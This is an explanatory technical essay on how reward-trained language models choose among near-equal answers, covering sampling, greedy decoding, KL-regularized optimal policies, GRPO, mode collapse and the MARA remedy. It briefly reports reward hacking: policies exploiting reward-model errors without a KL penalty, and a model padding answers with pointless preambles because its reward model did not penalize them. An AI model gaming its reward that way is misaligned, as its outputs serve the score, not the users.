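# Sampling versus Greedy Selection Among Near-Equal Outputs in Reward-Trained Language Models

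## The choice between equally good answers

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible continuations of a text and then selecting one. Developers commonly train such models on reward, a number that scores each answer, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Many requests have several good answers with almost the same score, and whoever deploys the model must decide how it selects among them. It can use sampling, which draws an answer at random according to specified probabilities, or greedy selection, which always gives the top option.

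Suppose a user asks for a name for a grey kitten. Ash, Pebble and Misty are all good answers, and Cat is a weaker one. A scoring system rates Ash 0.90, Pebble 0.89, Misty 0.88 and Cat 0.40. Few owners would mind getting Pebble instead of Ash, but a system that always returns the highest-scoring name would suggest Ash for every grey kitten because it scores 0.01 higher than Pebble.

### From reward to probabilities

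*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. A trained language model is a policy. For the kitten's name, it might give Ash a probability of 0.40, Pebble 0.30, Misty 0.25 and everything else the remaining 0.05. The reward that shifts these probabilities usually comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict how good an answer is. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can instead use a pass/fail reward, which is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for any other.

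Training does not pursue reward alone. Developers keep a copy of the model as it was before reward training, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The quantity to maximise is then

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. If the reference model gave each of the four names a probability of 0.25 and the policy now always answers Ash, the divergence is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the policy instead chose evenly among Ash, Pebble and Misty, the divergence would be only about 0.29. β sets the strength of this KL penalty, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that maximizes its reward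 without a penalty ends up exploiting the model's errors. The penalty also affects ties because the ideal policy under this objective (the reference probabilities, reweighted by the exponential of reward over β) keeps some probability on every answer that the reference model could give.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt from the policy (64 in that paper) and scores them. It then makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable.

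The trained model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Before drawing a token, the decoder (the program that picks the tokens) applies a temperature T by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the leading token approaches one, so greedy decoding is usually called "temperature zero".

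Most systems that sample first exclude the unlikely tokens. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) defines top-p, or nucleus, sampling as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p and drawing only from that set. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and p is 0.9, the last one is excluded. The main reason to exclude unlikely tokens is that the chance of drawing one grows with the length of the answer. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step. An answer of 500 tokens will then almost certainly contain at least one of them, and the model conditions everything afterwards on it.

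*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, found that maximising probability produced text more predictable than human writing, while unrestricted sampling produced text less probable than human writing. That work predates reward-trained chat models. Reward training concentrates the probabilities, as Aboulalaâ notes, so the tail of unlikely tokens is probably a smaller problem now than in 2019, and a lack of variety is probably a larger one.

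### What "the top answer" can mean

Greedy selection picks the top option, which can mean the most probable next token, the most probable whole answer or the answer with the highest reward. The first two can differ. Suppose a model begins its answer with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4). A has two equally likely endings, so the answers A1 and A2 each have a probability of 0.3. B has only one ending, so B1 has a probability of 0.4. Picking the most probable token at each step therefore gives A1 or A2, even though B1 is the most probable answer.

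Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it starts with A. The two endings are then exactly tied, and a fixed rule, such as their order in the vocabulary, has to break the tie. Suppose the result is A1. The most probable whole answer is B1, but a reward model might well give its highest score to A2, because its scores come from human comparisons and need not follow the policy's probabilities.

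Lowering the temperature does not recover B1 either. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token is A with probability 0.69, so A1 and A2 have about 0.35 each and B1 falls from the most probable of the three answers to the least probable, at 0.31. If the decoder could apply the same temperature to whole answers, B1 would rise to 0.47. Plain sampling at temperature 1 avoids this distortion. Aboulalaâ points out that sampling token by token reproduces the probabilities of whole answers exactly, whereas choosing the most probable token at each step does not always find the most probable answer.

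Beam search comes closer to the most probable whole answer by extending several partial answers at once. It suits translation, where the input largely determines the output. In open-ended writing it tends to produce bland, repetitive text, and according to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems no longer use it.

There is no obvious reason to want the single most probable text when the answer is long. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 positions, the text made of those tokens has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Much of the remaining probability may belong to other wordings of the same content. A policy can be nearly certain to recommend Ash even though each sentence it might use to do so has a tiny probability, so varied wording is poor evidence that the answers themselves vary.

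### Where chance enters

Chance first plays a part during training, because GRPO can only reinforce answers that appear in the groups it samples. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from just over half of all groups of 64, so luck partly determines which of several equally good answers gets an early lead.

The next place is decoding. A deployed system normally runs the policy without the reward model, so the scores of 0.90 for Ash and 0.89 for Pebble affect the output only through the probabilities the policy learned in training. Those might be nearly even, or they might be 0.99 and 0.01. A probability of 0.99 doesn't show whether the gap in quality was large or training magnified a tiny one. Greedy decoding widens the gap further because it always picks the most probable token. If each name is a single token, even a lead of 0.36 over 0.33 means the same name is chosen every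 time.

Reranking is the exception, because the system has reward scores available while the user waits. Lambert lists two uses for a reward model, supplying the reward in training and ranking finished drafts so that the system can return the highest-scoring one (best-of-n). The final choice among drafts can also be random. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing n drafts and picking one by a softmax over their scores, so each draft's chance is proportional to the exponential of its score divided by a temperature. The rule approaches ordinary best-of-n as this temperature falls towards zero, and approaches an even draw among the drafts, equivalent to sampling the model once, as it grows. This temperature is separate from the decoder's, which acts on token probabilities, and a reranking system could set both.

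### Four scores, worked through

Suppose a reranker has one draft of each kitten name. At a temperature of 0.1, the softmax gives Ash a weight of e^9, Pebble e^8.9, Misty e^8.8 and Cat e^4. Dividing each weight by the sum of all four gives the probabilities.

| Rule | Ash (0.90) | Pebble (0.89) | Misty (0.88) | Cat (0.40) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
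| Even draw among the top three | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.890 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.366 | 0.331 | 0.300 | 0.002 | 0.889 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.280 | 0.277 | 0.274 | 0.170 | 0.807 |

The two middle rules, the even draw and the softmax, each lose about a hundredth of a point. The even draw requires someone to set a cutoff for good answers in advance. The softmax needs no cutoff, but it picks Cat, a poor name for a kitten, about once in 400 requests, or roughly 2,500 times in a million. At a temperature of 1, the softmax hardly favors good answers over bad ones, so 0.1 is the right temperature only relative to the spread of these scores.

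Sampling might add variety in return for the small loss. A user who asks again can get something new, and a large number of users will not all receive the same name. On tasks with a checkable answer, a second draw may succeed where the first failed, a possibility that pass@k measures. Sampling also makes it less likely that every user gets a faulty answer. If Ash has a fault that the scorer missed, greedy selection gives that fault to everyone, while the even draw gives it to a third of users but also exposes users to any faults in Pebble and Misty. If all three are equally likely to have a hidden fault, the expected number of faulty answers is the same under both rules.

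Another argument for sampling, from Aboulalaâ, is that if a continuation is correct in 45 per cent of similar contexts, a model should write it 45 per cent of the time, because always writing it would over-represent it. That seems right for text meant to resemble human writing, but it is bad advice when a user needs the one correct answer to a question. If three candidates have chances of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 of being correct, always giving the first succeeds 45 per cent of the time, while sampling in proportion to those chances succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. The kitten example is different because all three names are good answers. Much of the disagreement over sampling depends on which of these situations a request belongs to, and this cannot be determined from the policy's probabilities alone.

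The example also assumes that the scores measure quality on a fixed scale, where 0.40 is plainly bad. The standard reward model that Lambert describes learns only from differences between scores, which it converts through a logistic curve into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. The gap of 0.01 between Ash and Pebble gives a 50.25 per cent probability that a person prefers Ash, practically a coin toss. The gap of 0.50 between Ash and Cat gives Ash only 62 per cent, which is too low to show that Cat is a bad answer. Adding ten to every score would change none of these probabilities, so describing the loss as "one per cent of the reward" would be meaningless.

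The scores also contain error. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) distinguishes the true reward from the proxy reward that a system has, and the four scores here are proxies. Suppose each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. With no other information, the chance that Ash is really better than Misty is then about 68 per cent. Compared with always picking the top-scoring answer, an even draw would probably lower the average true reward by less than a hundredth of a point, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. But errors need not be independent. If a reward model is biased towards long answers, it will overrate all of them, and drawing among them won't correct the bias.

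### Exact ties, near-ties and partly correct answers

Two answers tie when they receive the same reward. Pass/fail rewards often produce ties because every program that passes its tests scores 1, however different the programs are. In GRPO, if a whole group ties, every answer's reward equals the group average, so the rewards contribute nothing to the policy update.

A near-tie is a difference smaller than the scoring method can reliably detect. It looks almost the same as an exact tie, but GRPO can magnify it when the group contains nothing worse. The original method in *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. A group scoring 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 comes out at +1.22, 0 and −1.22, exactly as a group scoring 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would. If Cat is in the group as well, the three good names come out at +0.62, +0.58 and +0.53, and training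 pushes all of them up by similar amounts. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version of the formula with a small constant in the denominator, to prevent division by a zero or near-zero spread. Unless the constant is large compared with the spread, a meaningless difference still counts in full. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division, so the three names without Cat would get +0.01, 0 and −0.01.

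Partly correct answers can produce what look like exact ties or near ties. Partial credit gives an answer that is partly right a reward between 0 and 1, so a program that passes seven out of ten tests might score 0.7. Two such programs that fail different tests tie exactly, although neither works. A program that passes 99 out of 100 tests scores 0.99, while a correct one scores 1.00, the same gap as between Ash and Pebble. If the failed test checks whether the program deletes the user's files, choosing at random between the two is a mistake, even though the loss in expected score is small.

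## How training turns small score differences into large preferences

After training, a reward gap of 0.01 can leave two answers almost equally probable or make one 22,000 times as probable as the other, depending largely on β, the strength of the KL penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive this relationship in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and conclude that the optimal policy under common settings has little variety. In mode collapse, a policy concentrates on one or a few answers when many would be acceptable. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that even perfect training would produce it, although researchers have often blamed it on flaws in the training process.

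The kitten names show why. With an even reference model, a policy that always answers Ash earns 0.900 at a KL divergence of 1.39, and a policy that chooses evenly among the three good names earns 0.890 at a divergence of 0.29. At β = 0.1, subtracting the penalty leaves 0.761 for the first policy and 0.861 for the second, so the second policy scores higher. At β = 0.001, the penalty is close to zero and the totals are 0.899 and 0.890, so the first policy scores higher.

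### The best policy under the penalty

Neither of these policies is the best possible one. To find it, write the objective as a single average over the policy's answers:

average of [ R(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Here R(y) is the reward of answer y, π(y) is its probability under the policy, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

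−β × average of log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets gives each answer a weight. Dividing every weight by their total, Z, turns the weights into a probability distribution:

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ G). The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals G.

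In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) had earlier interpreted this optimum as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In this interpretation, β sets how strongly the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that with no penalty, the update is infinite and the reward counts as absolute truth.

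Comparing two answers is easier than calculating either probability, because Z cancels:

log( G(y₁) / G(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β

The log-odds between two answers therefore start from the reference model's log-odds and shift by the reward gap divided by β.

### A gap of 0.01 at four values of β

If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, the odds between them are exp(gap/β). The table applies this formula to the four names. Its last column is the exponential of the policy's entropy, which is 3 for an even draw among three names and 1 for a policy that always gives the same name.

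| β | Odds of Ash over Pebble | Ash | Pebble | Misty | Cat | Effective number of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.280 | 0.277 | 0.274 | 0.170 | 3.93 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.366 | 0.331 | 0.300 | 0.002 | 3.03 |
| 0.01 | 2.72 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | about 10⁻²² | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | 22,026 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻²¹⁷ | 1.0005 |

The first two rows match the probabilities of a softmax reranker at the same temperatures, because β acts as a softmax temperature when the reference model gives the answers equal probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β and give the example of two answers whose rewards differ by 0.1. At that β, the odds favor the higher-reward answer by more than 10⁴³ to 1.

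These odds are far larger than the scores justify. Under the standard reward model that Lambert describes, a gap of 0.01 means the odds that a person prefers Ash to Pebble are 1.01 to 1. Setting β to 0.001 raises those odds to the thousandth power. If the scores have a typical error of 0.03, a reward model trained on a different sample of comparisons could easily score Pebble 0.01 higher than Ash, and the ideal policy would then favor Pebble by 22,000 to 1. Training would amplify a consistent bias in human ratings in the same way.

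Sampling from the policy in the bottom row is nearly the same as greedy decoding, because training has already put almost all the probability on Ash. Raising the decoder's temperature recovers only some of the variety. If each name is a single token, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, which still leaves Ash ahead of Pebble by about 148 to 1.

β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten, so a β of 0.1 that preserves near-ties under one reward model may destroy them under another.

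### When the reference model has a favorite

Reference probabilities are rarely equal. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a policy over 100 tokens in which a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. The log-probabilities under the reference model were about −4.05 and −5.95, so the common answer was nearly seven times as probable to begin with. The two are equally probable in the optimum when the reward gap divided by β cancels this head start:

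β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

The ratio formula predicts that the common answer is about 1.3 times as likely as the better answer at β = 0.15, but that the better answer is about 1.8 times as likely as the common one at β = 0.10. The preference in the simulation switched between those two values. At β = 0.01, the formula predicts that the better answer is about ten billion times as likely.

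Here a lower β helps, since the better answer has a clear advantage in reward. The same mechanism does little good in a near-tie. Suppose the reference model suggests Pebble twice as often as Ash. The crossover is then at β = 0.01 / ln 2, or about 0.014. Above that value, the policy mostly keeps the reference model's habit of saying Pebble. Well below it, the policy almost always says Ash on the strength of a difference that the scorer cannot reliably measure. Only a narrow range of β gives the two names similar probabilities, and that range differs from one pair of answers to the next. (With exactly equal rewards, which pass/fail checks often produce, β has no effect on the odds at all.)

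### Why nonzero probability is not enough

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They train a generator, which turns correct steps in mathematical solutions into wrong ones, against a reward model, which learns to spot the errors. They want the generator's errors to vary because the reward model would learn less from one kind of mistake repeated.

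To prove that the generator stays varied, they note that an exponential is always positive, so G gives every answer a positive probability if the reference model does. They conclude that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

The first step is correct, but it rules out very little. The policy in the bottom row of the table gives all four names a positive probability, but in a million requests it would suggest Pebble about 45 times and probably never suggest Misty. A language model's softmax gives every token a positive probability even when training includes no penalty, so this is true even of a completely collapsed model. Nucleus sampling then removes many of the answers that still have positive probability. A cutoff of 0.9 excludes Pebble at β = 0.001 and Misty even at β = 0.01.

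The better test is how much probability the good alternatives keep, and the settings of Juneja and colleagues do fairly well on it when reward gaps are very small. They use a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, each with a strength of 0.01. A more general formula from GX-Chen and colleagues shows that the two strengths add up, so the reward gap is divided by 0.02. The generator earns 1 for an error that the reward model misses and 0 for one it detects. If the reference model makes two errors equally often, and they succeed 51 and 50 per cent of the time, the optimal odds between them are about 1.6 to 1. At 60 and 50 per cent, the odds are 148 to 1, and the weaker error almost disappears. Juneja and colleagues note that the policy approaches a greedy strategy as the penalty shrinks.

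### How far training gets

Training would reach G if it ran to the optimum, but real runs usually stop earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that, in practice, using an explicit KL penalty often differs little from stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance from the reference model.

Stopping early could protect near-ties, because small gaps take effect slowly. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze idealized training without a penalty. At any moment, the log-odds between two answers change at the rate

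p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the policy's current average. For a policy with only two possible answers, this works out as 2 × p₁ × p₂ × gap. Starting from the same probabilities, a gap of 0.01 therefore moves the log-odds fifty times more slowly than a gap of 0.5. Training could all but eliminate Cat before it did much to separate Ash from Pebble.

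GRPO weakens this protection when it divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group containing only the three good names, this has the same effect as making β more than 120 times smaller. Such groups become common once training has removed the bad answers.

Sinha and colleagues go further and call collapse inevitable under any objective based on average reward, because each answer's update is proportional to its probability. An answer that gets ahead is reinforced more often and pulls further ahead. They say a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. Their conclusion seems right for near-ties without a penalty, but "inevitable" is too strong when there is one, since the ideal policy at β = 0.1 still gives the three good names similar probabilities.

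The optimal policy also depends on the form of the penalty. The calculations so far use KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the policy's answers. Some methods use the forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference model's answers, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated this version by accident. The optimal policy is then π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the kitten names, with β = 0.001 and an even reference, Λ is slightly above the highest reward, and the probabilities are 0.963 for Ash, 0.024 for Pebble, 0.012 for Misty and 0.0005 for Cat.

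*The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) describes the form of the penalty as a neglected key to preventing the loss of diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues think it matters less than β and the relative sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities. In the kitten example, the forward version cuts the odds of Ash over Pebble from 22,000:1 to about 40:1, but most users would still get Ash every time.

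### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

The ratio formula also suggests a remedy. Two answers have the same probability in the optimum when

R(y₂) − R(y₁) = β( log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) )

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the method that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, changes the rewards so that this condition holds for every good answer. It works on each batch of sampled answers as follows:

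1. The developer supplies a threshold τ, and any answer with a reward of at least τ counts as good.
2. From the good answers in the batch, the algorithm picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This answer is the anchor, z.
3. Every good answer y receives the adjusted reward R(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).
4. Every answer below the threshold keeps its original reward.
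5. Training continues as usual with these rewards.

Suppose the reference model is now uneven, β is 0.1 and τ is 0.85. Ash becomes the anchor because it is the most probable of the good names.

| Name | Reference probability | Original reward | Adjusted reward | Optimum without MARA | Optimum with MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.691 | 0.333 |
| Pebble | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.992 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
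| Misty | 0.05 | 0.88 | 1.130 | 0.057 | 0.333 |
| Cat | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Misty gets the largest increase because it is the good name the reference model is least likely to produce. Substituting the adjusted reward into the formula for G cancels the factor π_ref(y), so every good answer has the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β), regardless of how far its original reward was above the threshold. β now affects only how strongly the policy favors good answers over bad ones, so a developer can lower it to suppress Cat without favoring any of the other three names over the others.

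With the usual form of the penalty, an equivalent third step is to give each good answer the anchor's reward and calculate its KL penalty with the anchor's reference probability. This relaxes the penalty for good answers that the reference model rarely gives.

One limitation of MARA is that it equalizes the probabilities of exact token sequences. If there are a hundred acceptable ways to word a recommendation of Ash and ten for Misty, the optimal policy recommends Ash ten times as often. MARA needs no separate model to judge whether two answers differ in meaning, which makes it simple to add to existing training code, but it treats a new phrasing the same as a new idea.

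### Tests on language models and molecules

In the simplest language-model test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce either 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct, and anything else earned 0. They repeated this with several values of β and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which was already the more probable answer. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

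This result is clearer evidence for MARA than for the formula as an explanation of collapse. With equal rewards, the optimum should keep the original odds of answering 1 rather than 2. Unless those odds were already extreme, something else must have pushed the ordinary runs to a single answer. The cause may have been luck in the early samples, followed by the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe.

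A second experiment is closer to the problem of near-ties because it used a reward model to score open-ended answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, drawing five answers to each prompt. They set τ at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. To test the trained models, they drew ten answers per prompt at temperature 1 on a separate set of prompts, scored them with a different reward model, and estimated how many were distinct in substance. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a method that judges each answer against the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The ranges in the table are standard errors.

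| Training | Score from the second reward model | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

MARA with the forward penalty did best on both measures. The gain in distinct answers with the usual penalty is about one standard error, too small to mean much on its own. All the trained models scored below the untrained one on another measure, the average distance in meaning between answers. MARA with the usual penalty scored lowest (0.186, against 0.192 for RLOO and 0.220 before training).

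The ordinary methods hardly reduced the variety of answers here. GRPO produced 3.96 distinct answers out of ten, compared with 4.01 before training. A policy at the optimum for a very small β would produce close to one, but three passes through the data probably left the policy far from that optimum. The formula is better at showing the direction in which training pushes than at predicting how varied a particular model's answers will be.

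The chemistry experiments used a language model that writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward, between 0 and 1, combined predicted binding to a target protein, resemblance to known drugs, a limit on hydrogen-bond donors, and whether software could find a way to synthesize the molecule. One version of the task, SYNTH, accepted any synthesis route, while the other, ALL-AMIDE, required every step to be an amide coupling, a common and dependable reaction. Success was measured by the number of different high-scoring molecules found within 10,000 reward evaluations, so variety directly improves the result. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established method for such searches, and ran each version five times. The ranges below are standard deviations across runs.

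| Task and minimum reward | REINVENT | REINVENT with MARA |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 ± 186 | 6,834 ± 78 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 ± 407 | 1,796 ± 210 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 ± 184 | 5,635 ± 249 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 ± 88 | 1,235 ± 130 |

The gains range from about 4 to 12 per cent and depend on sigma, the setting that weights the reward in REINVENT. Across three values of sigma, MARA had the higher average in nine of twelve comparisons, but REINVENT had the higher average in three of the four at the middle value. MARA did not produce a broader range of chemical structures. On SYNTH at the 0.80 cutoff, the number of structurally separate clusters fell from 67 to 59. This fits the method, which gives individual molecules equal weight regardless of how similar they are.

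### Who decides what is good enough

With MARA, the developer sets the threshold for a good answer, τ. Ordinary training has a threshold too, though nobody chooses it directly. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (2026) points out that the optimum raises an answer's probability only if its reward exceeds a baseline that depends on the prompt. In the formula for G, this baseline is β log Z. For the four kitten names with an even reference, it is 0.862 at β = 0.1 and 0.899 at β = 0.001, so Pebble's reward of 0.89 exceeds it only at the higher β. Lowering β therefore also raises the threshold for a good answer, perhaps without the developer realizing it.

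An explicit threshold is easier to inspect but hard to set well. A fixed number makes sense when the scale has a known meaning, as with a pass/fail reward, but much less sense for a standard reward model, whose scores have no fixed zero. A percentile avoids that problem, but it only compares answers with each other, so the best answers in a batch pass even if every answer is bad.

Setting the threshold too low causes a different problem from setting it too high. With τ at 0.35, Cat passes, and the optimal policy produces it a quarter of the time. With τ at 0.895, only Ash passes, and MARA changes nothing. A threshold of 0.885 admits Ash and Pebble but excludes Misty, although the scorer cannot reliably distinguish Misty from either. At β = 0.001, with a reference model that gives each answer equal probability, Misty then has about one chance in a billion. MARA stops training from magnifying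 small score differences among answers above the threshold, but a small difference between an answer above it and one below it can still have an enormous effect.

It seems sensible to set τ using the scorer's measured error, far enough below the best score that an equally good answer would rarely fall below it. In the kitten example, where each score has an error of 0.03, a threshold of 0.80 would leave a comfortable margin and still exclude Cat. This only works when there is a clear gap between the scores of good and bad answers. If the scores run continuously from 0.90 down to 0.40, any cutoff will separate some answers that are practically equal.

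Sinha and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no threshold. They divide each answer's reward by its current probability, so that an answer gains nothing from being common, and the policy learns to choose each answer with probability proportional to its reward. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good targets, this reduced the distance between the learned and intended distributions from 0.028 to 0.003. The method suits tasks where bad answers score close to zero. With the kitten scores, a model trained this way would suggest Cat 13 per cent of the time, and adding ten to every score would raise that to 24 per cent.

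A well-placed threshold still depends on accurate scores. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a model, trained with a different method for increasing diversity, that learned to add pointless preambles because its reward model did not penalize long-windedness. Removing the preambles raised its quality score on a separate benchmark from 2.739 to 3.302. A threshold based on that reward model would have accepted the padded answers. MARA could make this kind of error worse, because it gives the largest increases to good-scoring answers that the reference model considers improbable. At β = 0.1, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million would gain about 1.3 points if the anchor's probability were 0.5. Some of those answers will be valuable discoveries, but a reward model has probably had the least training data on unusual answers.

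## Pass or fail rewards and the many correct answers

A pass/fail reward gives every correct answer a score of exactly 1, so there are no small score differences between them for training to magnify. Suppose a user asks for a prime number between 20 and 30. The only correct answers are 23 and 29. Let the reference model answer 23 with probability 0.36, 29 with probability 0.24, and 27, which is wrong, with probability 0.40. The reward gives no reason to favor 23 over 29, yet models trained this way often lose much of their variety. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the reward itself, the KL penalty or the route that training takes.

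### Every mixture of correct answers is optimal

Without a KL penalty, training maximizes only the probability of a correct answer. A policy that answers 23 with probability p and 29 with probability 1 − p earns an average reward of 1 whatever p is. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes the general point that a policy is optimal whenever it gives no wrong answers, so infinitely many policies are optimal and all earn the same average reward.

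Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) state the opposite in a proposition in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, that without an explicit entropy bonus, any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct answer. An even split between the two primes is a counterexample, since it earns 1 and no policy can earn more.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Ma and colleagues treat the problem as a linear program, in which the possible policies form a region with corners, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer. A linear program of this kind has an optimum at a corner, but when two corners tie, every point on the line between them is also optimal. Ma and colleagues show in their appendix that any distribution over correct answers reaches the maximum, but they then consider only the corners. The proof therefore supports only the claim that *some* optimal policy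 gives a single answer.

The proposition is false, so something other than the reward must determine how probability is divided among the correct answers. If it were true, collapse would be the goal of training, and better optimization would only bring it about sooner. Ma and colleagues still have good evidence that policies become more concentrated in practice. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using GRPO with no KL penalty, the model's average confidence, calculated from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on a set of competition problems.

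### The filtered model

A KL penalty breaks the tie among the policies that are always correct by favoring the one closest to the reference model. That policy is the reference model with its wrong answers deleted and the remaining probabilities rescaled, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. In the example, dividing 0.36 and 0.24 by their total of 0.60 gives 0.6 for 23 and 0.4 for 29.

To see why it is the closest, let A be the probability that the reference model answers correctly. For any policy q that gives only correct answers,

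KL(q ‖ π_ref) = KL(q ‖ filtered model) + log(1/A)

The last term is the same for every such policy, and the term before it is zero only when q is the filtered model. With A = 0.6, the filtered model's divergence from the reference model is 0.51. The divergence is 1.02 for a policy that always answers 23 and 1.43 for one that always answers 29.

The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), and then rescales. The table shows the result for the primes.

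| β | 23 | 29 | 27 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.482 | 0.321 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.367 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.597 | 0.398 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.00003 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 |

The odds of 23 over 29 are 1.5 in every row, and the optimum approaches the filtered model as β falls. But at β = 0, the penalty disappears and the tie returns. In theory, a pass/fail reward with any positive penalty solves the problem of near-ties.

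A very small β also gains almost nothing here, because at 0.1 the optimal policy is already wrong only three times in 100,000. How small β needs to be depends on how often the reference model is right. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the share of correct answers they want, μ, and calculate β from it:

β = 1 / [ log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A)/A ) ]

For the optimal policy to be right 90 per cent of the time, β should be about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10 per cent of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Harder problems need a lower β. If the reference model is right once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 is still wrong 31 per cent of the time. Using a single β for a whole training set therefore leads to different accuracy on different prompts.

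### How accuracy outweighs variety

The filtered model scores higher under the objective than every other policy once β is small enough. Training may not reach it, so the objective's ranking of the other policies also matters. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, of which the first three are correct. The last column below is calculated from his numbers.

| Policy | Answers 1, 2, 3 (correct) | Answers 4, 5 (wrong) | Share correct | KL from reference |
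|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Nearly filtered | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335 | 0.028, 0.042 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Concentrated | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
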